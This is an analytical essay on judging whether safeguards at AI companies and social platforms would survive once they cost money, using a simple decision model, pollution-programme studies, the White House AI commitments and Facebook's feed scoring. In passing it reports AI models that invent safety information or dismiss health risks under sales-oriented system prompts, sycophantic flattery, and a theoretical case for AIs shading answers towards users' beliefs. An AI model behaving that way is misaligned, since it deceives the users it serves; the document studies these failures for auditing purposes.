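# Judging whether AI safety improvements survive when they stop serving commercial goals

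## What it means for a safety improvement to depend on profit

Companies that run chatbots, social networks and video services try to reduce the harm their products do in many ways. They train AI models to flatter users less, adjust the software that ranks posts so that it spreads less outrage, and block harmful outputs such as instructions for making a weapon. A safeguard is any measure, setting, rule or trained behaviour meant to reduce harm in this way. A safety improvement is a measured fall in some harm after a company introduces a safeguard.

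Many safeguards also help the business. This makes them easier to introduce but harder to judge, because a company that keeps a profitable safeguard has not shown what it would do if the safeguard lost money. That judgment falls to an auditor, meaning anyone outside the product team who examines the safeguard, whether a hired firm, a regulator, a researcher or a journalist.

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. OpenAI, which withdrew an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT in 2025, has presented honest help as good business, although less flattery can look like a sacrifice because people enjoy praise. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company puts less weight on time spent than on whether people come back, and predicts that users the product helps will subscribe "for the long haul".

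Some experimental evidence suggests that users do not prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions and let some consult an ordinary chatbot and others one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less willing to use it again, a difference of borderline statistical significance. By contrast, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophancy raised users' trust, and that developers have few incentives to curb it because it drives engagement (measured use of a product, such as visits, time spent, clicks, comments and daily returns). The two results can both hold. The ordinary chatbot in the 2026 experiment already gave 63% more arguments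 for the user's leaning than against it, so the experiment measured the effect of adding flattery to an already flattering chatbot and did not test a blunt one.

The evidence on outrage is also mixed. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 742 people installed a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks. Time on Facebook fell by 9.2% and the number of advertisements seen there fell by 27%. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyses two A/B tests, which compare versions of a product given to randomly chosen users, on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. Each test covered 100,000 users. The stronger filter removed 95% of views of offensive posts but produced no significant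 change in visits or in advertisements viewed. The platforms differ, and the browser extension was also much stricter. It hid anything that about three people in ten would call toxic, which was some 7% of all the text on the page, while Nextdoor used a much higher threshold. A mild filter may therefore have almost no effect on advertising, even if a strict one reduces it by about a quarter.

Blocking harmful outputs has the clearest commercial case, at least when the customers are businesses. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially in finance and health care, pushed the company towards Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors.

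### Two questions that need separate answers

The commercial balance of a safeguard is what it earns or saves the company minus what it costs in lost usage, lost revenue, delays and computing. A safeguard is incentive-contingent if it lasts only while that balance is positive. It is robust if it lasts after the balance turns negative, whether because of the company's values, its governance, the law or the model's training. An incentive change is an event that alters the balance, such as a new rival, a lawsuit, a new owner or a change of government.

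Calling a safety improvement "incentive-contingent" is a prediction about how a company would act under different conditions, and doesn't imply bad faith. Managers can sincerely care about a harm but not enough to pay to prevent it.

Whether a safety improvement survives without profit depends partly on whether the company would keep it. For a recommender system, the software that selects and ranks posts or videos, that is nearly the only question, because the software applies whatever weights the company sets. With a language model, the safe behaviour can fail even if the developer leaves the safety training untouched. This can happen when a business deploys the model with a sales target in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user types. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) reports tests of this kind on eight leading models. Claude Opus 4.5 never failed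 badly, but six of the others did in 17–41% of scenarios, for example by inventing safety information or dismissing serious health risks.

Conversely, a model may keep to a behaviour under every prompt an auditor tries, and its developer may still train the behaviour out of the next version because it reduces sales. An auditor therefore has to judge the company by its decisions and the model by experiments on it, because good results on one do not carry over to the other.

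### What goes into the commercial balance

Money reaches a safeguard, or drains away from it, through several channels.

| Channel | Effect on the commercial balance | Event that could turn it against the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| User retention | People stay with a product that serves them well | A rival wins users with a more flattering or more gripping product |
| Business customers | Firms pay for a model that keeps secrets and resists misuse | Rivals offer similar performance at a lower price |
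| Advertisers | Brands avoid appearing next to abuse | Advertisers stop looking, or come to need the audience more |
| Lawsuits | Fewer injured people means fewer claims | A court or legislature narrows liability |
| Regulators | Visible safeguards ward off fines and stricter rules | A new government regards the safeguard as a nuisance |
| Staff | Some researchers prefer a careful employer | Hiring gets easier, or pay matters more |
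| Press | Fewer scandals | Public attention moves elsewhere |
| Computing cost | Filters and checks use processors that could serve customers | Chips become scarce |
| Launch delay | Testing postpones income from a new model | A rival releases first |

The channels differ a good deal in strength. Pressure from advertisers is weaker than their public statements imply. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that many advertisers voiced concern after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and that the average price of a thousand advertising views there fell from $1.75 to $0.68 in 2023. By 2024 it had risen to $2.23. Liability may also be weak, at least for the largest harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI companies are more concerned about falling behind competitors than about a rare and uncertain claim for damages, however large.

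Staff departures over a company's priorities have hurt at least one AI developer. Anthropic exists partly because seven OpenAI employees thought their employer put too much emphasis on commercial products and left to found a competitor. Regulators can either reward or penalise a company's stance on safety. Kahn describes officials in the Trump administration who were sceptical of Anthropic's safety positions or openly hostile to them, so the stance that pleased banks also hurt the company politically.

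The computing power and delay that safety work requires are almost entirely costs to a developer. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* states that the company's revenue tracks its available computing power, so processors used to screen conversations for danger are not earning revenue. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also told a podcast that his company's safety work makes "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" harder to bear (Fortune, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is little doubt that safety work has this effect.

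### Stating a claim that evidence can test

A usable claim about a safeguard names the harm, how it is measured, the baseline for comparison, the channels that currently support the safeguard, and the event that would reverse each channel. An auditor can't check a claim as vague as "This company takes flattery seriously."

Conlon and Schwardmann measured flattery by sending 60 fixed opening messages, each leaning one way on some decision, to 102 models from 17 companies. They counted how many arguments in each reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it. An auditor using that method could report that the share of supporting arguments from an imaginary chatbot fell from 62% to 55% between two versions. The report could add that subscriptions and business customers support the change, but that a move from subscription to advertising income would undermine the first source of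 support and a price war would undermine the second. Both events are plausible. OpenAI counts advertising among its ways of making money, and Amodei says he objects to advertising because it gives companies a reason to make products addictive. According to Kahn, price is the most likely reason Anthropic would lose business customers, who pay extra for small advantages and may stop when the models become more alike.

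The choice of baseline can be especially misleading. All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments, and the average has shown no significant trend since 2024. A company that compares its new model with its own worst release can therefore announce a large safety improvement when it has only caught up with other companies. The measure of harm matters just as much. Nextdoor's first, weaker trial hid comments only after a user had reported them. It cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, because most people had read a comment before anyone reported it. Counting filtered comments would have made both trials look successful.

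### A small model of the company's choice

Suppose a company keeps a safeguard whenever

B + wH > 0

and drops it otherwise. B is the commercial balance in dollars per year. H is the harm the safeguard prevents, counted in cases per year. The weight w is the amount of money the company will give up to prevent one case, so w = 0 describes a company that cares about nothing except profit, and a large w describes one that will bear real losses.

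While B is positive, the inequality holds for w = 0 and every larger value, so a purely commercial company and a conscientious one both keep the safeguard. The probability of observing the safeguard is therefore 1 whatever the value of w. By Bayes' rule, observing it does not change an auditor's beliefs about w, even if the observations continue for ten years.

Once B turns negative, the two companies make different choices. Keeping the safeguard requires wH to exceed the loss, so w must be greater than −B/H, the loss divided by the number of cases prevented.

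In an invented example, a safeguard prevents 10 serious cases a year and brings in $2 million more than it costs, so B is $2 million. The company keeps it, but profit alone could explain that. Then a rival appears, customers start to leave, and B falls to −$5 million. If the company still keeps the safeguard, w is at least $5 million divided by 10, or $0.5 million per case. If the company drops it, w is lower.

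A single decision therefore only gives a bound on w. Further decisions can narrow the range. If a company keeps the safeguard at a loss of $5 million but drops it at a loss of $12 million, its w is between $0.5 million and $1.2 million. Small losses provide little evidence, because if B had fallen only to −$100,000, keeping the safeguard would have shown a willingness to spend $10,000 per case but given no basis for predicting what the company would do at fifty times that price.

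Real prices of this kind are rare, but *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) comes close to providing one. It analyses an experiment that changed a social media feed to make it harder for users to discover content. The average user saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts for every rupee of advertising revenue lost, a cost of 0.4 rupees per post. A platform that knew this cost and still adopted the change for safety would reveal a w of at least 0.4 rupees per post. Refusing the change would be weaker evidence of a lower w. The change cut time on the platform by 35%, and a company might well refuse it because a targeted filter could achieve the same reduction in toxicity for less.

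### Where the model falls short

Different parts of a company pursue different goals. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes several layers of targets inside such firms. Teams use experiments that typically run for one or two weeks to decide whether to launch a feature, while other goals run over six to twelve months and the company as a whole watches daily users and revenue. Each layer can have its own B, and quite possibly its own w. A chief executive who would gladly pay for a safeguard may never hear that a product team dropped it to meet a target.

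The sign of B can depend on the time horizon. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. When Facebook gave some users fewer quality safeguards, they were more active after one month but less active after two years. An auditor who looked at YouTube in week three would have seen a company apparently accepting a loss for the sake of quality. But if its managers expected watch time to recover, they could have made the change for profit alone, with w equal to zero. The inference therefore depends on what decision-makers believed B to be at the time, over the period they cared about, and outsiders seldom know this without internal documents.

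H raises a similar difficulty. If the managers in the invented example thought the safeguard prevented 5 cases a year rather than 10, then keeping it at a loss of $5 million implies a w of at least $1 million per case. Dropping it might mean that they cared little or doubted it worked.

The law also changes B directly. An expected fine of $8 million for removing the safeguard turns a balance of −$5 million into +$3 million, so keeping the safeguard is again no evidence of the company's values. An auditor who wants to know whether the harm will stay low can include the fine, but should then ask how secure the law is. Estimating w requires removing the fine from the calculation first.

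Promises work the same way, but more weakly. A voluntary commitment is a public promise of conduct that no law requires, and breaking one harms a company's standing with its customers, its staff and the press. An exception clause, which lets the company lower its standard in stated circumstances, reduces that harm in advance.

### Whether profit is a good enough reason

If a safeguard will pay for itself indefinitely, what the company would do if the safeguard were unprofitable may hardly matter. Most people trust a lock manufacturer without asking about its values. Hobbhahn makes a careful version of this argument for AI in *The case for AGI safety products*. His company, Apollo Research, does research and sells tools for monitoring AI agents, so he has a stake in the answer, and he admits he worries about his own motivated reasoning.

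He is writing about AGI, which he defines as systems that can carry out research projects that would take an expert six months or longer. He thinks these systems will be scaled-up descendants of present ones, so much of today's safety work will still apply to them. He also thinks some problems that customers already pay to solve overlap with the dangerous ones. For example, businesses want to stop their AI agents from leaking private data or deleting databases, and a monitoring system good enough to catch that could be adapted to catch an agent deliberately working against its developer. Customers provide fast feedback and a lot of data, and investors provide more capital than charities usually can. Security accounts for roughly 5–10% of IT spending, and he thinks safety could plausibly claim a similar share of an AI economy.

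*The case for AGI safety products* describes limits to this argument. Theoretical work and most governance work have no clear market. A firm that starts by selling safety tests to AI developers may also get "pulled sideways" if those developers will pay more for capability tests. The argument depends mainly on whether what a company learns from protecting today's customers applies to much stronger systems. If it does not, the commercial work is a distraction.

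Economic theory partly supports the argument. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Each firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β governs how quickly errors fall as data accumulates. Each additional batch of data saves less than the one before, so investment stops when another batch would cost more than it saves. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because part of each firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. The developer's training benefits all the firms at once, but it may invest too little because the fees it negotiates with them return only part of the value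 it creates. A legal minimum raises investment in this model, though a strict one lowers profits and could drive the developer out of the market. The analysis covers common, low-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic ones.

A more basic objection to relying on the market is that customers pay for what they can see, so profit rewards the appearance of safety. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the advertised ones. Suppose a user expects an answer of 50, and the AI's own evidence, on a topic where it is weaker than advertised, points to 60. A more precise AI would trust its evidence further and tend to give answers further from what the user expects. If users check all answers equally often, the company therefore does best with an AI that exaggerates and reports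 perhaps 65. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy moves some answers towards what users already believe, perhaps to 55, because fewer users will check them. No pattern of checking makes fully truthful reporting optimal, even though the theory includes no direct reward for agreeing with users. This theoretical result assumes that the company cares only about looking reliable. But that is close to what a positive B describes, and it suggests that more vigilant customers would not by themselves close the gap between looking safe and being safe.

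The strength of the objection depends on who suffers the harm and how soon they find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less reason to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when they fall on people outside the transaction, such as the victims of sexual images generated without their consent. A bank whose AI agent leaks account records notices quickly, knows whom to blame and can switch suppliers. Profit may be enough to keep a safeguard in place in that case, as long as the bank has a choice of suppliers. The person in the generated image was never a customer and can't switch suppliers, so a filter that protects her depends much more on w, on the law, and on whatever the model's training has made hard to undo.

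## Setting a starting expectation from past voluntary commitments

A base rate is the share of similar cases in which something happened. An auditor needs one before examining any one company, because a detailed account of good intentions is persuasive whether or not such intentions usually last.

Suppose, for illustration, that three in ten comparable safeguards survive once they lose money. An auditor then finds a board minute approving a costly delay, and judges such a minute three times as likely at a company whose safeguard would survive as at one whose safeguard would not. The odds of survival rise from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of about 56%. An auditor who ignored the base rate and started at even odds would reach 75%. Evidence that the company kept the safeguard while it was profitable would leave the starting 30% unchanged, because both kinds of company would do that.

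AI is too young to have many such cases. The best substitute is pollution, where governments and trade associations have run voluntary programmes since the early 1990s. US law has required manufacturers to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since 1987, whether or not they joined a programme, so researchers can use these reports to compare firms that joined with firms that didn't.

### Why members look better than they are

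Firms choose whether to join a voluntary pollution programme, and they often join for reasons that would have changed their pollution anyway. A manufacturer that has already ordered cleaner equipment can sign a pledge at no extra cost and take the credit when the equipment arrives. If enough firms like that sign up, members will cut pollution faster than non-members even if the programme has no effect.

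Heavy polluters also have reasons to join, since membership offers some protection from regulators and campaigners. This creates a different error, because firms that join after an unusually bad year tend to improve even without help. Researchers deal with both problems by modelling the decision to join and then estimating the effect of membership among otherwise similar firms, or by comparing each plant with its own earlier record.

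The correction can decide the result, as it did for the 33/50 programme. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the programme in 1991 and asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA later reported that participants had cut their releases by 51% and other firms by 38% (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016, *Is there Life after Death?*). Even without the correction, the difference was only 13 percentage points. The baseline year was 1988, three years before the programme began, so cuts that firms had made before the EPA invited them counted towards the goal.

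Researchers who corrected for selection disagree about how much of the effect remains. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999), Khanna and Damon found that participation by chemical firms led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Participation also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. B, the commercial balance, was negative over one year and positive over several, so a firm that cared only about profit could still have had reason to join.

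Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied firms from 19 industry groups and attributed the fall in pollution between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme. Their follow-up, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (2011), covered 2,034 facilities owned by 197 participating companies and compared those that had made their own commitments with those that had not. This comparison is useful because the EPA gave its publicity to the parent company, so an individual facility gained little by signing. The facilities that signed cut their releases no more than the others.

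By contrast, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) reports significantly faster reductions among participants, though the effect weakens when the analysis uses firm-level participation data. Hoang and colleagues studied about 20,000 facilities and found reductions of as much as 66% during the programme. The studies may disagree partly because they include different chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty on the ozone layer, already restricted two of the programme's 17 chemicals. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, in the magazine Resources, reports that one analysis excluding those two found that participation raised emissions.

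33/50 is also one of the few programmes whose after-effects researchers have measured. Hoang and colleagues found that participants cut the targeted releases by a further 20–30% between 1996 and 2013, after the EPA had stopped awarding certificates. The same team's later paper, *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2018), examined how participants made their cuts, using data on some 12,000 plants. During the programme, participants were more likely than other plants to adopt measures to prevent waste and to treat or recycle it. After 1995, they were still more likely to adopt treatment and recycling measures, with a shift towards treatment, but no longer more likely to adopt prevention measures. A likely reason is that a treatment unit stays in place once a firm has paid for it, while redesigning a process to create less waste takes continued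 effort from staff who have other work.

### Programmes with no penalty for failing

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a clearer case. The US trade association created it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and graded their own progress. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

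King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's toxicity-weighted emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. The firms that joined polluted more than their peers. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members and, in some versions of the analysis, more slowly. The slower pace disappeared when King and Lenox compared firms with their own past, so they were more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm.

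Meanwhile the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could have published an accurate chart of its own falling emissions, but firms outside the programme could have published one showing at least as large a drop. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care might have helped by turning outsiders' attention to the non-members. If so, a comparison between the two groups understates the programme's benefit to the public, although it is still right about the members.

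The result is worse over a longer period. Between 1988 and 2001, in a sample of 3,278 plants, those owned by member firms raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. This estimate corrects for which firms chose to join. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by an average of 4% a year.

From 2005 the programme required members to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. The original codes prescribed procedures but let each firm decide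 how much to pollute. If the certifiers checked against the same kind of standard, a plant could pass inspection without reducing its emissions.

When a firm joins a voluntary programme can also be informative. In 1995 the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to limit greenhouse gases. The industry hoped it would head off legislation. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities, of which 62 joined at the opening ceremony, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out. Early joiners reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity more than non-members did, but late joiners did not, and neither did members as a whole.

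The early joiners had already invested more in pollution controls and faced more political pressure, so they had more to lose if the programme failed. The late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that never joined, and most of the credit was available to them once the government had announced that the programme was working. The estimated size of the early joiners' advantage is doubtful because it implies that an average utility joining early would have cut its emissions rate by about 70% in four years, which is hard to believe of an industry that ran mostly on fossil fuel. The difference in direction between the two groups is more credible.

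Resources reviews programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan and finds effects from zero to 28%, with 33/50 at the high end. Programmes aimed at energy use achieved less than 10%, usually about 5%. One of them, the EPA's Climate Wise, had small effects that vanished within two years.

### Promises that reached their deadline

Those figures describe how much a programme changed its members' conduct, but an auditor may also want to know how often companies meet targets they set for themselves. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) identified 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting carbon emissions ended in 2020. Of these firms, 88 missed their targets and 320, or 31%, stopped reporting on them. For example, when 2020 came, the Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its target in its financial statements, and it had adopted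 new ones for 2025 and 2045 (Columbia News Service, *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, 2025).

The base rate of failure depends heavily on how an auditor counts the missing targets. Among firms with a known outcome, 88 of 721 failed, or 12%. If every target that disappeared was also a failure, the figure is 408 of 1,041, or 39%. The true rate is probably closer to 39%, since a firm that has met its target has good reason to say so.

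Companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. Share prices, media sentiment and environmental ratings showed no significant response, according to *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary by the research team on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. In 2025, 84% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a climate target, according to *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026). An auditor can learn little about w, the amount a company would give up to prevent harm, from a promise that most large US companies make and can drop with almost no consequences.

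### Soy and banking: two commitments that became expensive

In most of these programmes, the incentives faded or stayed weak. Cases in which a commitment was profitable for years and then began to cost money are rarer but more relevant to the auditor's question.

In 2006, the companies that buy most of Brazil's soy agreed not to buy any grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon, after a Greenpeace campaign aimed at their customers. This agreement, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, was stricter than Brazilian law, which generally lets landowners in the Amazon forest clear a fifth of their property. In 2024 Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy-producing state, passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies that take part in such agreements. Court challenges delayed the law until January 2026. That month Abiove, which represents the main traders, announced that it was leaving the moratorium.

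The agreement had by then lasted nearly twenty years, which showed that the traders would keep it while European customers wanted it and nobody charged them for it. After Abiove left, the legal limits on clearing remained, and individual traders could still offer deforestation-free soy to buyers who asked. The traders gave up the part that went beyond the law, their common rule against soy from legally cleared land.

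The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, collapsed faster. Its members promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. Membership helped a bank's standing with investors and governments until Republican officials in the United States began to treat it as possible collusion against oil and gas companies. The six largest American banks left in the weeks around the start of 2025. The remaining members voted in April to relax the alliance's central requirement, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left anyway, and the alliance closed in October.

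Its guidance on setting targets stayed public. Several of the banks that left said they would keep their own climate goals, but Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 goal for financed emissions. The political pressure was mainly about membership, so a bank could escape much of it by resigning and still reduce the emissions it financed. How each bank treated its own targets afterwards is therefore better evidence about w than its resignation.

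Both cases are famous because the commitments collapsed. Commitments that survive attract less attention, so an auditor can't estimate a failure rate from these two cases. They are more useful for showing which parts of a commitment are likely to fail. The companies first dropped the shared obligation that went beyond what the law or their own customers still required, and kept the rest.

### What AI companies did with their White House commitments

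In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered testing for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated images and audio, public reporting, research on harms to society, and using AI for social benefit. No law enforced them, and the White House did not set up a way to monitor them.

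In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the text of the commitments into 30 indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company received one point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence and zero if not. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

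The average in the published results is 53.3%, although the abstract gives 54% and other versions of the paper give 52%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%. On securing model weights the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The body of the published paper gives 22.9% for this commitment, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none scored full marks. Even with two points out of three for each of the other five, the average would be 20.8%.)

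Timing mattered here much as it did in Climate Challenge. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, a high score partly reflects what a company was doing before it signed. The study has no measurements from before 2023 and no comparison group of non-signers, so it can't separate the effect of the commitments from selection.

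If profit explains which promises companies keep, low scores should cluster among promises that bring no commercial return. The table lists some of the indicators with a rough judgement of the commercial return for each.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence | Likely commercial return |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 | High, because it doubles as advertising |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 | Small, but joining costs little |
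| Report unsuitable uses of the model | 15 of 16 | Moderate, because warnings may limit liability |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 | Low |
| Test for every risk the commitments list | 2 of 16 | Low, and testing delays launches |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 | Low |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 | High, because it protects the company's main asset |

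Most of the table fits the commercial explanation, but the last row does not. A company that sells access to a secret model would lose a great deal if an employee stole the weights, so the profit motive should support security more than most other safeguards.

Differences in disclosure could also explain the scores. Wang and colleagues measured what companies had published, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security may say nothing about it to avoid helping thieves, and would then score zero, whereas every company wants to announce its capabilities. If this explanation is right, the scores would look much the same even if all 16 companies had kept every promise. Some of the zeros may not reflect conduct, because several signatories mostly build on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to guard.

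Secrecy is a poor explanation for some of the other low scores, such as those for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. The average score there was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. So the scores can overstate conduct as well as understate it, and the commercial explanation is still plausible but not established. An inspector with confidential access could test that explanation by checking whether the companies with no published security measures have any.

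### Which features predict that a commitment will last

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, King associates effective programmes with pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules. The best example of a real sanction comes from nuclear power, where the US industry's own safety body can pass its plant inspection findings to the government regulator. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had done so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

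Voluntary commitments can have small effects even when firms are penalised for breaking them. Denmark gave energy-intensive firms a carbon tax rebate if they signed an efficiency agreement, and made them repay it in full if they broke the agreement. Energy use fell by 2–8%. In the programmes that *Resources* reviews, stronger incentives increased participation more than they increased what each firm achieved.

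Outside checks have a weaker record than their reputation suggests, as certification under Responsible Care shows. They probably need to measure the harm itself, and someone has to be able to act on the result. Measurable targets make that possible. Darnall and Sides, whose analysis pooled nine earlier studies, partly blame weak goals for voluntary programs' disappointing results (*Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations*, Environmental Protection, 2008). But measurable targets are not enough if they are too easy to meet. German industry met most of its 1995 climate commitments five years early, but in cement, the only sector with enough data for a comparison, efficiency had improved at about the same rate as in the previous two decades.

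These lessons apply only partly to AI. AI has nothing like the compulsory reporting of toxic releases, and King and Lenox noted that a study such as theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. An auditor of an AI company usually has to rely on what the company chooses to publish, including its own safety framework, unless a law requires more. Progress is also harder to measure. Tonnes of benzene released in 1988 and 1995 can be compared directly, but a test of harmful outputs can go out of date when the next model appears. Some of the White House promises, such as "empowering trust and safety teams", have no natural unit of measurement.

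The small number of leading AI developers should make it easier for them to watch one another, as it did for nuclear operators. But regulation had reduced competition between the nuclear companies, while AI developers compete hard on price and speed. The lasting effect of 33/50 on treatment equipment may not carry over either, because a filter that checks every conversation uses computing power every time it runs, and the company can switch it off without dismantling anything. If a promise has no penalty, no outside measurement and a running cost like this, an auditor should start well below even odds that it would survive a change in incentives. The auditor should raise that estimate only for evidence that a purely commercial company would have been less likely to produce.

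## Reading a company's internal trade-offs: Facebook's news feed

Large online services run A/B tests on most changes before launching them. Some tests show that a safeguard reduces harm but also reduces visits or revenue. Whether managers launch it anyway can change an auditor's starting estimate of whether safety improvements will survive when they stop serving commercial goals. The method is to collect as many of these tests as possible and record how much harm each safeguard prevented, how much it reduced visits or revenue, and whether the company launched it.

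An auditor needs experiment results, which give the size of both effects, and launch memos, which show what measures managers looked at before they approved a change. The auditor also needs files on rejected proposals. These should include tests that a team ran but never submitted, since staff who know what their managers will refuse may not ask. Team goals and the rules that tie them to pay show what staff stood to gain or lose by proposing a safeguard. An auditor of a chatbot can ask for the same documents, for instance on OpenAI's April 2025 launch decision.

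The lists of launched changes that companies publish are misleading on their own, because they include only safeguards whose trade-offs managers accepted. Such a list can put a lower limit on w, the amount the company will give up to prevent one case of harm, but not an upper limit. A company that launched five safeguards that required giving up little, and rejected fifty that required giving up a lot, would publish the same list as a company whose staff had thought of only those five.

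Outsiders rarely see the rejected proposals. Facebook is an exception for 2018 to 2021, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, shared more than 1,300 internal documents with Congress, and journalists later obtained them. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, a directory compiled by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, includes launch memos, goal reports and a paper called "Integrity Tradeoffs". Haugen was a critic of the company, so the collection may over-represent decisions that staff disliked. It also has gaps, and the size of the loss is not public for several important decisions.

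### How the feed scored posts

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. In January 2018 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He presented this as a sacrifice and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook.

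Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe internal documents showing that the company also wanted to reverse a fall in comments and other activity. Time on the site did decline in tests that August, but the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to a later internal note that Metz cites in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the change also raised revenue. An auditor who had only Zuckerberg's announcement would have recorded that the company gave up engagement for its users' well-being, when the commercial balance, B, was in fact positive.

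Staff had just over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also looked at experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The final scale gave:

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for a reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or for a reshare without added text
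- 15 points for replying to an event invitation (Hagey and Horwitz give 30)
- 30 points for a "significant" comment, message or reshare

A comment counted as significant if it had about five or more different words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. To rank posts on a scale like this, software typically estimates how likely the viewer is to interact with a post in each way, multiplies each estimate by its weight and adds the results.

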